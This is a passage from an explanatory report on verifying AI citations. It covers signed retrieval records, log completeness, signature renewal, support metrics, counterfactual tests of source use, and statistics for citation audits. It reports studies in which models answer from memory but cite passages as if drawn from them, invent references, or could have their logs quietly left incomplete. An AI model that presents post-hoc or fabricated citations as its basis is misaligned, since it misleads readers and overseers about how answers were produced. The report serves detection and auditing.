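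Signing is optional even for archives. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a set of draft recommendations by US federal agencies and cultural institutions, suggests that libraries that don't need outside trust services could build on PREMIS, an established standard for preservation metadata. One of the draft's examples of good evidence is a test in which staff deliberately alter a file to see whether their checks detect the change. An AI company could run the same test on its own log.

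A publisher's signature remains valid after a retraction. If the journal withdraws the drug A report, the signature still correctly shows that the journal published it, so a checker also has to look up the article's current status.

### Three drafts for signed agent records

Three proposals from 2026 would give AI agents a common format for signed records. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. All three are individual submissions, not adopted standards, and each expires within six months unless its author updates it.

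*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a single file containing everything an agent did in one session, with a hash chain and an optional signature. The chain covers seven fields, such as the time and the tool's name, but leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs. This is a serious gap for citations, because in a retrieval log the inputs contain the page's address and the outputs contain its text. Someone could replace the drug A trial with a study of eye surgery in both places, and the chain would still pass its check. Stone omits these fields on purpose, so that software can shorten long outputs and remove passwords. Hashing the inputs after removing the passwords, and adding a hash of the full output to each row, would close the gap while still allowing both.

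AIVS also has a short format that suits citations better. It uses about 200 bytes to sign a page's address and hash, the time, and the version of the software that read the page.

The full file includes its own checking program and public key so that recipients need nothing else, but a forger could replace both. Stone recommends a separate registry for anyone who needs to know whose key it is. Farley is stricter and tells checkers to reject keys that arrive with the record, because a signature that verifies under a forger's own key is "strictly worse than no signature at all".

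*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a receipt that covers a single tool call. The signed part includes hashes of the input and the output, so a swapped page would no longer match its receipt. Both the agent and the party that delegated the task can sign the receipt. However, the signed part identifies the tool only by name, so two search engines that both go by "web_search" would look identical.

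Receipts in Farley's format, Acta, record whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. Farley stresses that a receipt marked "allow" does not show that the tool ran. Receipts can optionally include a hash of what the tool returned.

| | AIVS | XAIP | Acta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record covers | A whole session | One tool call | One permission decision |
| Hash protects the retrieved text | No, except in the short format | Yes | Optional |
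| Who signs | The agent's operator, optionally | The agent and, optionally, whoever delegated the task | Whoever issued the decision |
| Source of the time | The signer | The signer | The signer, plus an optional entry in a public log |
| Draft expires | 8 March 2027 | 3 January 2027 | 2 March 2027 |

XAIP is the closest fit for retrievals, and Acta handles missing records and private fields most carefully. None of the three has standard fields to record which passages entered the context or which claims cite them. A company could put a full retrieval record inside one of these formats, but, as with PROV, companies would first have to agree on the fields.

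### Finding what the log leaves out

A log can pass every check even if a source is false or the model never used it. It can also pass if it is incomplete, because a retrieval that the company never recorded leaves no gap in the tree.

Other people's records can expose some of the missing entries. Suppose the journal's server logs 1,000 visits from the AI company in one day, each with an identifier sent by the company's system, but the company's log contains only 990 of those identifiers. The company then has to explain the ten missing entries. This comparison doesn't cover answers drawn from cached copies or licensed collections. The journal's log could also be false, especially if the journal earns money for each visit.

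The comparison is more reliable if both sides sign their messages. For each visit, the company could sign a request that includes the visit's identifier, and the journal's server could sign a receipt with the same identifier and the hash of the page it delivered. If each side keeps what the other signed, this prevents the company from denying a visit and the journal from inventing one.

xkumakichi warns that two signatures are not two independent observations if the same operator controls both keys, and that two separate parties can still collude. In a consumer chatbot, the app that passes on the question and the agent that searches the web often belong to one company, so a second signature from the app would add little. A signature from the website would add more, but the website would have to take part.

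Users can also help detect missing records. The company could attach a signed promise to each answer, similar to those certificate logs issue, that a record with a given hash will be in the log within an hour. A user who saved the promise could later demand an inclusion proof, and if the company failed to produce one, the promise would be evidence against it. The company would not know which users had saved their promises, so deleting any record would be risky.

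Baskaran and colleagues add a third party, a broker that licenses articles to AI companies and keeps the ledger. The publisher and the AI company each report a hash of the page, and the broker fetches 5% of the pages itself and compares all three hashes. A publisher that reported false hashes for 14 pages would have about a 50% chance of having at least one of them checked, and for 59 pages the chance would be 95%. Pages that change often would cause false alarms. The researchers also concede that an AI company could leave out events, or copy the text into a separate system that reports nothing. They describe a design and an evaluation plan but report no test results.

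### Keeping signatures valid for years

People may need to check these records years later, and signatures do not stay secure forever. Someone who breaks a signature algorithm in 2035 can forge a document that the journal appears to have signed in 2026, and nobody will be able to tell it from a real one by the signature alone.

To keep a signed record verifiable, the company obtains a new timestamp before the old algorithm is broken. The new timestamp uses a stronger algorithm and covers the record, its signature and its old timestamp. It proves that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it, which a timestamp obtained after the break could not do.

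A weak hash function is harder to fix, because someone has to hash the original text again with a stronger one. A company that has deleted its captured copies can't do that, and its old hashes gradually lose their value as evidence. Evidence Record Syntax, an IETF standard from 2007, specifies procedures for both kinds of renewal.

Old public keys also need to be kept. In xkumakichi's format, a checker looks up the signer's current keys, so a genuine receipt can become unverifiable once the signer retires the key that signed it. FADGI recommends that institutions plan for checks that fail, expire or give no clear result. An expired certificate, for example, is a reason to look for other evidence and does not mean that the record is false.

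Renewal became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Three days before reporting the weaknesses, they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had urged everyone to switch as soon as possible in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*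 (2026).

The public therefore can't tell whether the findings affect Ed25519, the signature algorithm that AIVS and XAIP require and that every Acta checker must support. The post-quantum standards replace algorithms for signing and for agreeing on keys, but not ordinary hash functions, so the advice to switch suggests that Merkle trees are safer than the signatures on their roots. Neither company has confirmed this.

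*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. AIVS and XAIP do poorly by that measure, because replacing Ed25519 would require a new version of either format. Each Acta record names its own algorithm. For new systems, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, one of the NIST standards. An ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. For a system that produces 20 million records a day, signing each record individually would add about 66 GB a day, whereas signing one Merkle root an hour would add about 79 KB a day.

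Newer algorithms can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. A company that expects to need its records for decades could sign each root with two algorithms based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA, so a forger would have to break both.

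## Checking whether the source supports the claim and shaped the answer

If the record for the drug A answer passes every cryptographic check, it shows that passage 12 was in the context when the model wrote that the drug lowers systolic pressure by about 7 mmHg. It doesn't show whether the passage supports that sentence, or whether the model took the number from the passage or already had it in memory. To check support, a person or a program compares the sentence with the passage. Checking whether the model used the passage is harder because the answer looks the same either way, so researchers change what the model reads and ask the question again.

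### What counts as support

The usual standard is called "attributable to identified sources". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines it first for sentences that make sense on their own and then for sentences that depend on context. For example, nobody can check "It also works in older patients" without knowing that "it" is drug A. Some citations are attached to even less text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a citation on the single word "tallest", where the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

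A simple way to apply the standard is to put "according to the citation" in front of a statement and ask whether the result is accurate, as Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) told their AI judge to do in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. A false statement can pass this test if the source is wrong.

Their study was part of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST. One answer discussed how Taylor Swift's age has affected her relationships and included a sentence about John Mayer. The first source cited for that sentence was a timeline of Swift's boyfriends.

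| Part of the claim | In the cited passage? |
|---|---|
| Mayer was 11 years older than Swift | Yes |
| He had a reputation as a playboy | Yes |
| The age gap and his reputation strained the relationship | No |
| Swift felt taken advantage of | No |

A human judge and OpenAI's GPT-4o both graded this "partial support". The rest of the claim may well be accurate, since a magazine page elsewhere in the collection reports both the strain and Swift's feelings. The answer cited two other passages for the sentence, but to save time the judges read only the first citation of each sentence. A grade of "partial" therefore means that the first passage doesn't fully support the sentence, but another cited passage could support the rest.

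TREC scores the grades as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The average over the two citations is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and the average over the three sentences is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. A system that cites rarely but carefully will do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

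### How well automatic checks agree with people

An entailment check uses a model, often a small one, to estimate how likely it is that a claim follows from a passage. It needs little enough computation to run on every citation, and some systems use the result to rewrite answers to fit the evidence. The main alternative is to give a large language model written instructions and ask it for a grade. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a judge has to notice. A test claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The cited page is on the right topic, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails.

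Human review is slower and usually covers only a sample of claims, but it provides the standard for judging automatic checks. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, people graded 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch, and GPT-4o gave the same grade 56% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement, given how often the people and GPT-4o used each grade. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, while the people found none in 35%. For another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably came from people deferring to the grade they had seen.

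Human judges also make mistakes. Another person who regraded 537 of the disagreements sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original human judge about a third of the time. Some of the original judges had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage. Others rated sentences as fully supported when the passage didn't back them, perhaps because they already knew the topic.

Later studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Leung and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on a report to which they had added many false claims and unsuitable sources. When the models judged whether a source backed the facts, their kappa with the final human-reviewed labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the expensive models were not measurably better than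 the cheap ones. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the human reviewer started from labels that six AI judges had produced.

AI judges agree with people more when the evidence is short and exact. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where models had to back clinical claims with verbatim quotes, the AI judge's kappa was 0.86 with one human annotator and 0.81 with another, compared with 0.85 between the two annotators. The tool in *GANDR* (2026), which checked legal answers, agreed with people much less. Its kappa with two people was only 0.28, though they agreed well with each other (0.85) on which of four verdicts to give. The tool and the people often agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different verdicts.

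A checker that works on one kind of text can fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) measured how often a checker ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims but 0.53 on one set of long answers, where a measure that compares only the wording of claim and source scored 0.91. Anyone who relies on an automatic check should first test it on examples of their own material that people have labeled.

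A second AI judge is not a good substitute for human labels. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. The two models reached a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels.

Checkers also tend to agree on the easy cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* compares three checkers on 300 citations, most of which were sound. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was at least 0.90 on which citations were supported, but at most 0.30 on which to flag. An auditor who used only one checker would get a list of flagged citations, most of which the other two would not flag.

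These errors matter less when comparing whole systems, because many of them average out. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight OpenAI model ranked the competing systems much as NIST's assessors did, although its scores on single topics varied more. Automatic checks can therefore show that one product cites better than another, but a person should read the passage before calling a particular citation wrong.

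### Changing a fact to see which version comes back

A model can cite a document that supports its claim even if the claim came from memory. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from memory and then looked for a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that people generally assume this causal link without verifying it.

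Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test for it with a method called counterfactual value substitution.

1. Find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the same question again.
4. If the false value comes back, the model relied on the passages. If the original comes back, the model relied on memory. If neither or both come back, the case is normally left undecided.

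For example, when they changed the date of the first iPhone in the passages to 1967 and asked when Apple made it, a model answered June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. The answer, though wrong, came from the passages. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the correct year, 1037, and again cited two passages. Neither passage still contained that date, so the model must have supplied it from memory.

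The test covered six open-weight models, five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama family. Each model answered 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question. In a model's name, the number before the B is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims answered from memory | Of those, share with a citation | Share of claims from the passages with a citation |
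|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often didn't cite sources when instructed to. The other four cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, presumably because they have stored more facts, but Llama-3.1-8B did so about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

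These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The table above uses shifts of 18 to 40 years. The researchers also tried smaller and larger shifts on two of the models.

| Shift in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting a wildly implausible date is good judgement, and a model that does so might have relied on the passage if the date had been believable. The smallest date shift is therefore the best guide to ordinary use, and it gives the lowest rates. Qwen2.5-7B also answered more claims from memory when the prompt included examples of cited answers, at 12.6% with four examples compared with 5.4% with none.

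Qwen2.5-14B sometimes repeated altered information but flagged it as a possible error. After the researchers changed the date of the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer gave the 2029 date with two citations, then added that the dates looked too high and might be an error. About a quarter of its cases included an objection of this kind. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as coming from the passages because the model reported the false date. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

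### Why entailment checks miss these claims

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment checks could identify the claims that came from memory. On all six models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and three other entailment models did no better. According to the researchers, a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage does support the claim and an entailment check cannot detect that the claim came from memory.

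That explanation is convincing for ordinary use, but it doesn't fit this experiment well. The researchers ran the checks on the edited passages, which no longer agreed with the remembered answers. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, and none of the passages cited for them contained the claimed date. The checker should have rated these claims lower than the others, yet on average it rated them slightly higher. It seems to have matched the topic and missed the changed date.

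A better checker would probably flag that a passage dating the Seljuk Empire to 1866 does not support 1037. But it would catch the mismatch only because someone had edited the passage. In normal use the passage would give 1037, and even a perfect checker would correctly mark the claim as supported.

The researchers also looked for a test that takes less compute because it doesn't require a second answer. The most useful clue was how much the passages changed the model's confidence in the date. At most 45% of the claims this method flagged had come from memory, so false alarms outnumbered correct flags. The method detects only that a model could have answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of those.

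### How far the results generalise

All six models are small by current standards, and none is recent. If the trend with size continues, larger models would answer from memory more often, but nobody has shown that with this test. The developer of a large commercial model could check, since substitution requires only editing the passages and asking again. A retrieval record with captured copies would make this easier.

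The test also works only for claims that contain a number, usually a date. About 70% of the answers to the factual questions contained a suitable number, compared with only about a fifth of the answers to two other sets of questions that called for long explanations or lists. The rates for those two sets were lower, at 4.5% and 2.4%, but they are based on only four and three claims from memory, respectively.

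Even when the test works, its result applies only to the changed value, not to the whole sentence. In one example, the researchers asked the model who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit* and changed the film's date to 1952 in the passages. The model wrote that Jerry Reed played the part in the 1977 film. The date came from memory, but the model may still have read the actor's name in the passages.

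Three graduate students judged 120 cases from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the protocol had labelled the answer as coming from the passages, but the students thought it had come from memory. In most of those 18, the model had followed the edited passage while objecting to it.

In an earlier round of checks, human reviewers found a more serious error. The researchers had left the original dates in the passages' titles, so a model could read the true date there and appear to have remembered it. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Other studies that swap facts in this way could have the same problem.

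### Removing a passage, or planting words in one

Another way to test whether an answer used a passage is to remove the passage and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that does this for each retrieved document in turn. The system scores the change from 0 to 1, with 80% of the score based on the answer's wording and 20% on its citations. It then gives each document one of four verdicts.

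| | Removing it changes the answer a lot | Removing it changes the answer less |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| **Not cited** | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

(A "hallucinated citation" here is a real document that appears to have had little effect, not an invented source.)

The researchers ran the system with a small Qwen model on 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one document. It answered 53.53% of them correctly and scored 71.55% for citing the documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Neither figure measures whether the cited documents shaped the answer. The researchers switched off the removal test for this run because it would have required 11 answers per question, one with all ten documents and ten more with a different document removed each time.

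Their evidence about which documents the model used comes from a single example. Asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly said yes and cited the two right documents. The removal test classed only one of those as used and seven uncited documents as influential.

This evidence is limited because the cutoff for "influential" is normally the median score for the question, so about half the documents will pass it however small their effects are. In this example the average score was 0.97 out of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, even the two below the cutoff must each have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, which can happen when a model rephrases an answer without changing its meaning. The four verdicts are a useful way to report results, but the study can't show how often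 cited documents go unused.

Removal and substitution also measure different things. Suppose the search for drug A returns the trial report and a news article that both give 7 mmHg. If a tester removes the report, the model can still take the number from the article or from memory, so the report will look unimportant even if the model relied on it. If the tester instead changes 7 to 12 in both documents, the answer will show whether the model used the retrieved text or a number from memory, but not which document it used.

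Abbas and colleagues compared the two approaches. Scores based on removing one passage at a time identified claims that came from memory only a little better than guessing, at 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where guessing is 0.5. Because the correct answers in this comparison came from the substitution test, the result shows that the two tests disagree but doesn't prove that removal is the worse measure of influence.

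A third test keeps the facts the same and checks whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

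The citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, did no better. However, Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the edited cartoon summary could count as following instructions, because they had told the model to answer only from the passages and the summary now contained part of the answer.

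### Does it matter where a claim came from?

Most evaluations of citations measure only support, and there is a good case for that. A reader who opens the trial report wants to know whether drug A lowers blood pressure by 7 mmHg. The report is equally good evidence whether the model read it before writing the sentence or found it afterwards. Human experts often write down what they know and then look up a reference, and nobody calls that deceptive if the reference supports the claim. Readers can check support themselves, but they would need access to the model to test whether it used the source. Answers from memory can even be better, as the Seljuk example shows. In the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, human judges found the answers with citations added afterwards better supported on average.

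The argument for caring about origin is that a citation also indicates to readers how the system reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where source documents are complex and readers may be unable to judge whether they support a claim. Those readers trust the answer partly because they think it rests on the cited document. Abbas and colleagues go further, arguing that a passage that agrees with a claim but did not produce it lacks "confirmatory power."

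That goes too far, because the trial's results are the same however the model found them. But a citation chosen to match an answer can hide evidence against it. Suppose a model learned the 9 mmHg figure from the drug A preprint, which the researchers later corrected. Its search returns four passages that give 7 mmHg and an old copy of the preprint that gives 9. The model answers 9 and cites the preprint. The citation passes any test of support, even though four of the five retrieved passages contradict the answer.

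Where a number came from also matters to the people who have to fix errors. If the model had taken 9 mmHg from the preprint, the developer could correct the answer by removing that copy from the index. If the number came from the model's training, the model might repeat it even after the removal and cite another source.

So a supporting source is enough for a reader who opens it and knows the rest of the evidence, but many readers do neither. Tests of whether a source shaped the answer are not yet reliable enough to label individual citations for those readers. A company can still tell readers when its software added a citation after the answer was written, since it knows the order of its own steps. It could also check each claim against every passage in the context instead of only the cited one. In the drug A case, a checker that compares numbers accurately would find the four passages that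 give 7 mmHg, without anyone needing to know where the 9 came from.

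## Auditing a system's citations

A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how often its citations fail. Checking one answer about drug A can fix only that answer, so someone has to check a sample of answers and use the results to estimate the failure rate for the rest. A full audit has eight steps.

1. Fix the population: which product, which versions, which dates and which answers count.
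2. Draw a random sample, with extra weight on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law.
3. Confirm that each cited work exists.
4. Check that the identifier, title, authors and text all belong to the same work.
5. Hash the captured copy and compare the result with the retrieval record.
6. Check whether the cited passage supports the claim.
7. Compare the company's log with one kept by a publisher or search provider.
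8. Report a separate error rate for each kind of failure, with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose a medical assistant produced a million citations in November, and 5% of them concern drug doses. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of those. The auditor therefore draws 150 dose citations and 150 others, and finds 6 failures in the first group (4%) and 3 in the second (2%). The overall rate is

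0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.1%.

Dividing all 9 failures by 300 would give a failure rate of 3%, which is too high because dose citations make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the population.

Someone has to decide which subjects an audit weights more heavily. For journals on digestive diseases, *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving priority to citations behind advice on follow-up intervals, transplant timing and cancer treatment. Auditors can also oversample cases on which their checkers disagree. *AtomCite* (2026), a study of software that checks page-level citations, included 60 such cases in a sample of 320. Its own, more lenient checker was right in 52 of the 60.

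An auditor without access to the logs has to send test questions, and has to send each one more than once. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieve substantially different sources even when the answers are similar. The sources varied most for small communities, so an audit limited to popular subjects would make the system look more stable than it is. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the standard tests of citation quality don't measure this variation.

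### What a clean sample of 300 shows

Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen citations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of the bound. The medical assistant could therefore still have produced nearly 10,000 bad citations in November. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 citations with no bad ones.

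The calculation assumes 300 independent draws, but citations in the same answer share a search and a context, so their errors may be correlated. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of competition maths problems, had the same complication. Its reviewers found no errors in 209 problems, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But the problems belonged to 149 families that each shared a program, and counting each family once raised the bound to 2.0%. If the 300 citations came from only 60 answers, a cautious auditor would count 60 draws and report a bound of about 5%. Splitting the sample also raises the bound, since 150 dose citations with no errors give a bound of 2% for doses.

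### Existence checks and their false alarms

An existence checker splits a reference into its title, authors, year and identifier. It looks up the identifier, or searches for the title if there is no identifier, and compares the record it finds with the reference. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes an open-source tool that queries Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Crossref holds the details publishers submit when they register DOIs. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar collect records from many places, including some for works without a DOI.

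All three have gaps. Many books, government reports and clinical guidelines have no DOI, and indexes built around journal articles cover them poorly. Coverage is also weak for works in languages other than English. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked up 1,987 core Chinese journals in OpenAlex and found 37% of them. For the journals it did cover, OpenAlex had 24% of the articles. Journal coverage ranged from 70% in biology to 8% in literature. A system that cites Chinese scholarship accurately could therefore look much worse than one that cites English sources just as accurately.

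Differences in how databases describe a work cause further false alarms. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools for finding research papers. The checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. The most common cause was a database listing the study under the title of another version. Other references had no DOI or the wrong first author, and one had the title "Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen".

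Errors in the auditor's software can do even more damage. The first version of İlter's 2026 preprint, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter then rechecked those 939 citations and found that none was invented. Among other errors, the software had copied text beyond the end of valid DOIs, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. A new audit that read the authors' source files found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%, with a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25%.

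Auditors should keep separate counts of citations that were invented, citations that were not found, and citations whose lookups never finished. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models without web search on questions about orthodontics, and recorded failed lookups separately. When they counted every unverified citation as an error, 89.8% of the responses contained some kind of hallucination. The figure fell to 74.2% when they excluded citations whose lookups had failed.

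A "not found" result also means different things for different models. For each of two models, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) checked by hand 100 titles that had no match in a large database.

| What the title referred to | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A real work, title correct | 21% | 3% |
| A real work, title garbled | 51% | 24% |
| No real work | 28% | 73% |

Checkers also miss some invented references, especially those that contain real details. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a tool that relies on Semantic Scholar alone and missed 6 of 100 known fabrications. Nine of the 13 invented references that İlter found combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. A work listed in an index may also not exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries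 in Google Scholar that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them.

### Five detection tools compared

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound. The last column here is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
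|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Even the most cautious tool, HalluCiteChecker, wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references and missed almost half of the problematic ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute these mistakes to errors in reading PDFs, incomplete databases and limits on how often the tools can query them, among other causes. They recommend using the tools only for a first screening.

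The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. "Problematic" covered wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as well as invented works. Results may also depend on how a tester counts minor warnings. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, who developed RefChecker, count only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. They ignore differences in year or venue and check unresolved references a second time by web search. One of their scans cost about four cents per paper.

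A larger test also found many false alarms on references from real papers. In *CiteAudit*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge 3,586 genuine references in a test set they had constructed, and it wrongly flagged none. But it wrongly flagged 1,380 of about 2,890 genuine references collected from real papers. Their own tool wrongly flagged only 100 of those and caught all 467 faulty ones, though they designed both the tool and the test. When they replaced the tool's AI judge with exact text matching, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 86% to 23%, because real references often contain abbreviations and small typos.

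### Why most flags can be wrong

A much more accurate checker would still produce mostly false alarms if invented references are rare. At the 0.39% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, 10,000 references would include 39 invented ones. A checker that catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 1.5% of real ones would flag about 37 invented references and 149 real ones.

- Invented references: 10,000 × 0.39% = 39
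- Invented references caught: 39 × 95% ≈ 37
- Real references wrongly flagged: 9,961 × 1.5% ≈ 149
- Total flags: 37 + 149 = 186

Only about one in five of the checker's flags is correct. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, and *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a parasitic infection, uses the same arithmetic. If the checker wrongly flagged 28% of real references, as HalluCiteChecker did, it would raise about 2,800 false alarms. If a chatbot had invented 10% of the references, about 88% of the original checker's flags would be correct.

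A person has to examine the flags, because few auditors will know the checker's false alarm rate on their own material precisely enough to subtract the expected false alarms. If the true rate were 1.8% instead of 1.5%, the same 186 flags would imply that fewer than 0.1% of the references were invented.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a simple routine that *Nature*'s news team used to check whether cited works exist. The team tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked through the cited journal's archives. They checked the 100 publications that an AI tool had ranked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 remained unclear, partly because some cited regional journals in languages other than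 English.

A flag can have serious consequences. The chairs of ACL 2026 had experts confirm every flagged reference before rejecting more than 100 papers that the conference had already accepted.

A citation audit is better with two reviewers than with one. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two people classified the models' citations independently and agreed 80.9% of the time. They settled disagreements by searching PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and then CNKI, a Chinese database. They classed any article they couldn't find as fabricated, but an audit should have a separate category for articles that can't be found.

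Reviewers should also examine some of the citations that the checker passed, to learn what it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets out the statistics for this kind of check, which requires a random sample of the items a filter left out. In the example, 9,814 references pass. If a random sample of 300 contained no invented references, it would show that at most about 1% of those that passed, or 98, are invented. This bound is correct but much higher than the true number, which is 2.

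### Checking the text, the support and the log

After confirming that a work exists, the auditor compares the title and authors registered under its identifier with those in the answer and the retrieval record. The auditor also compares the hash of the captured copy with the hash in the record. If the company has deleted the copy under its normal rules, the citation should count as "not assessed" rather than as a pass.

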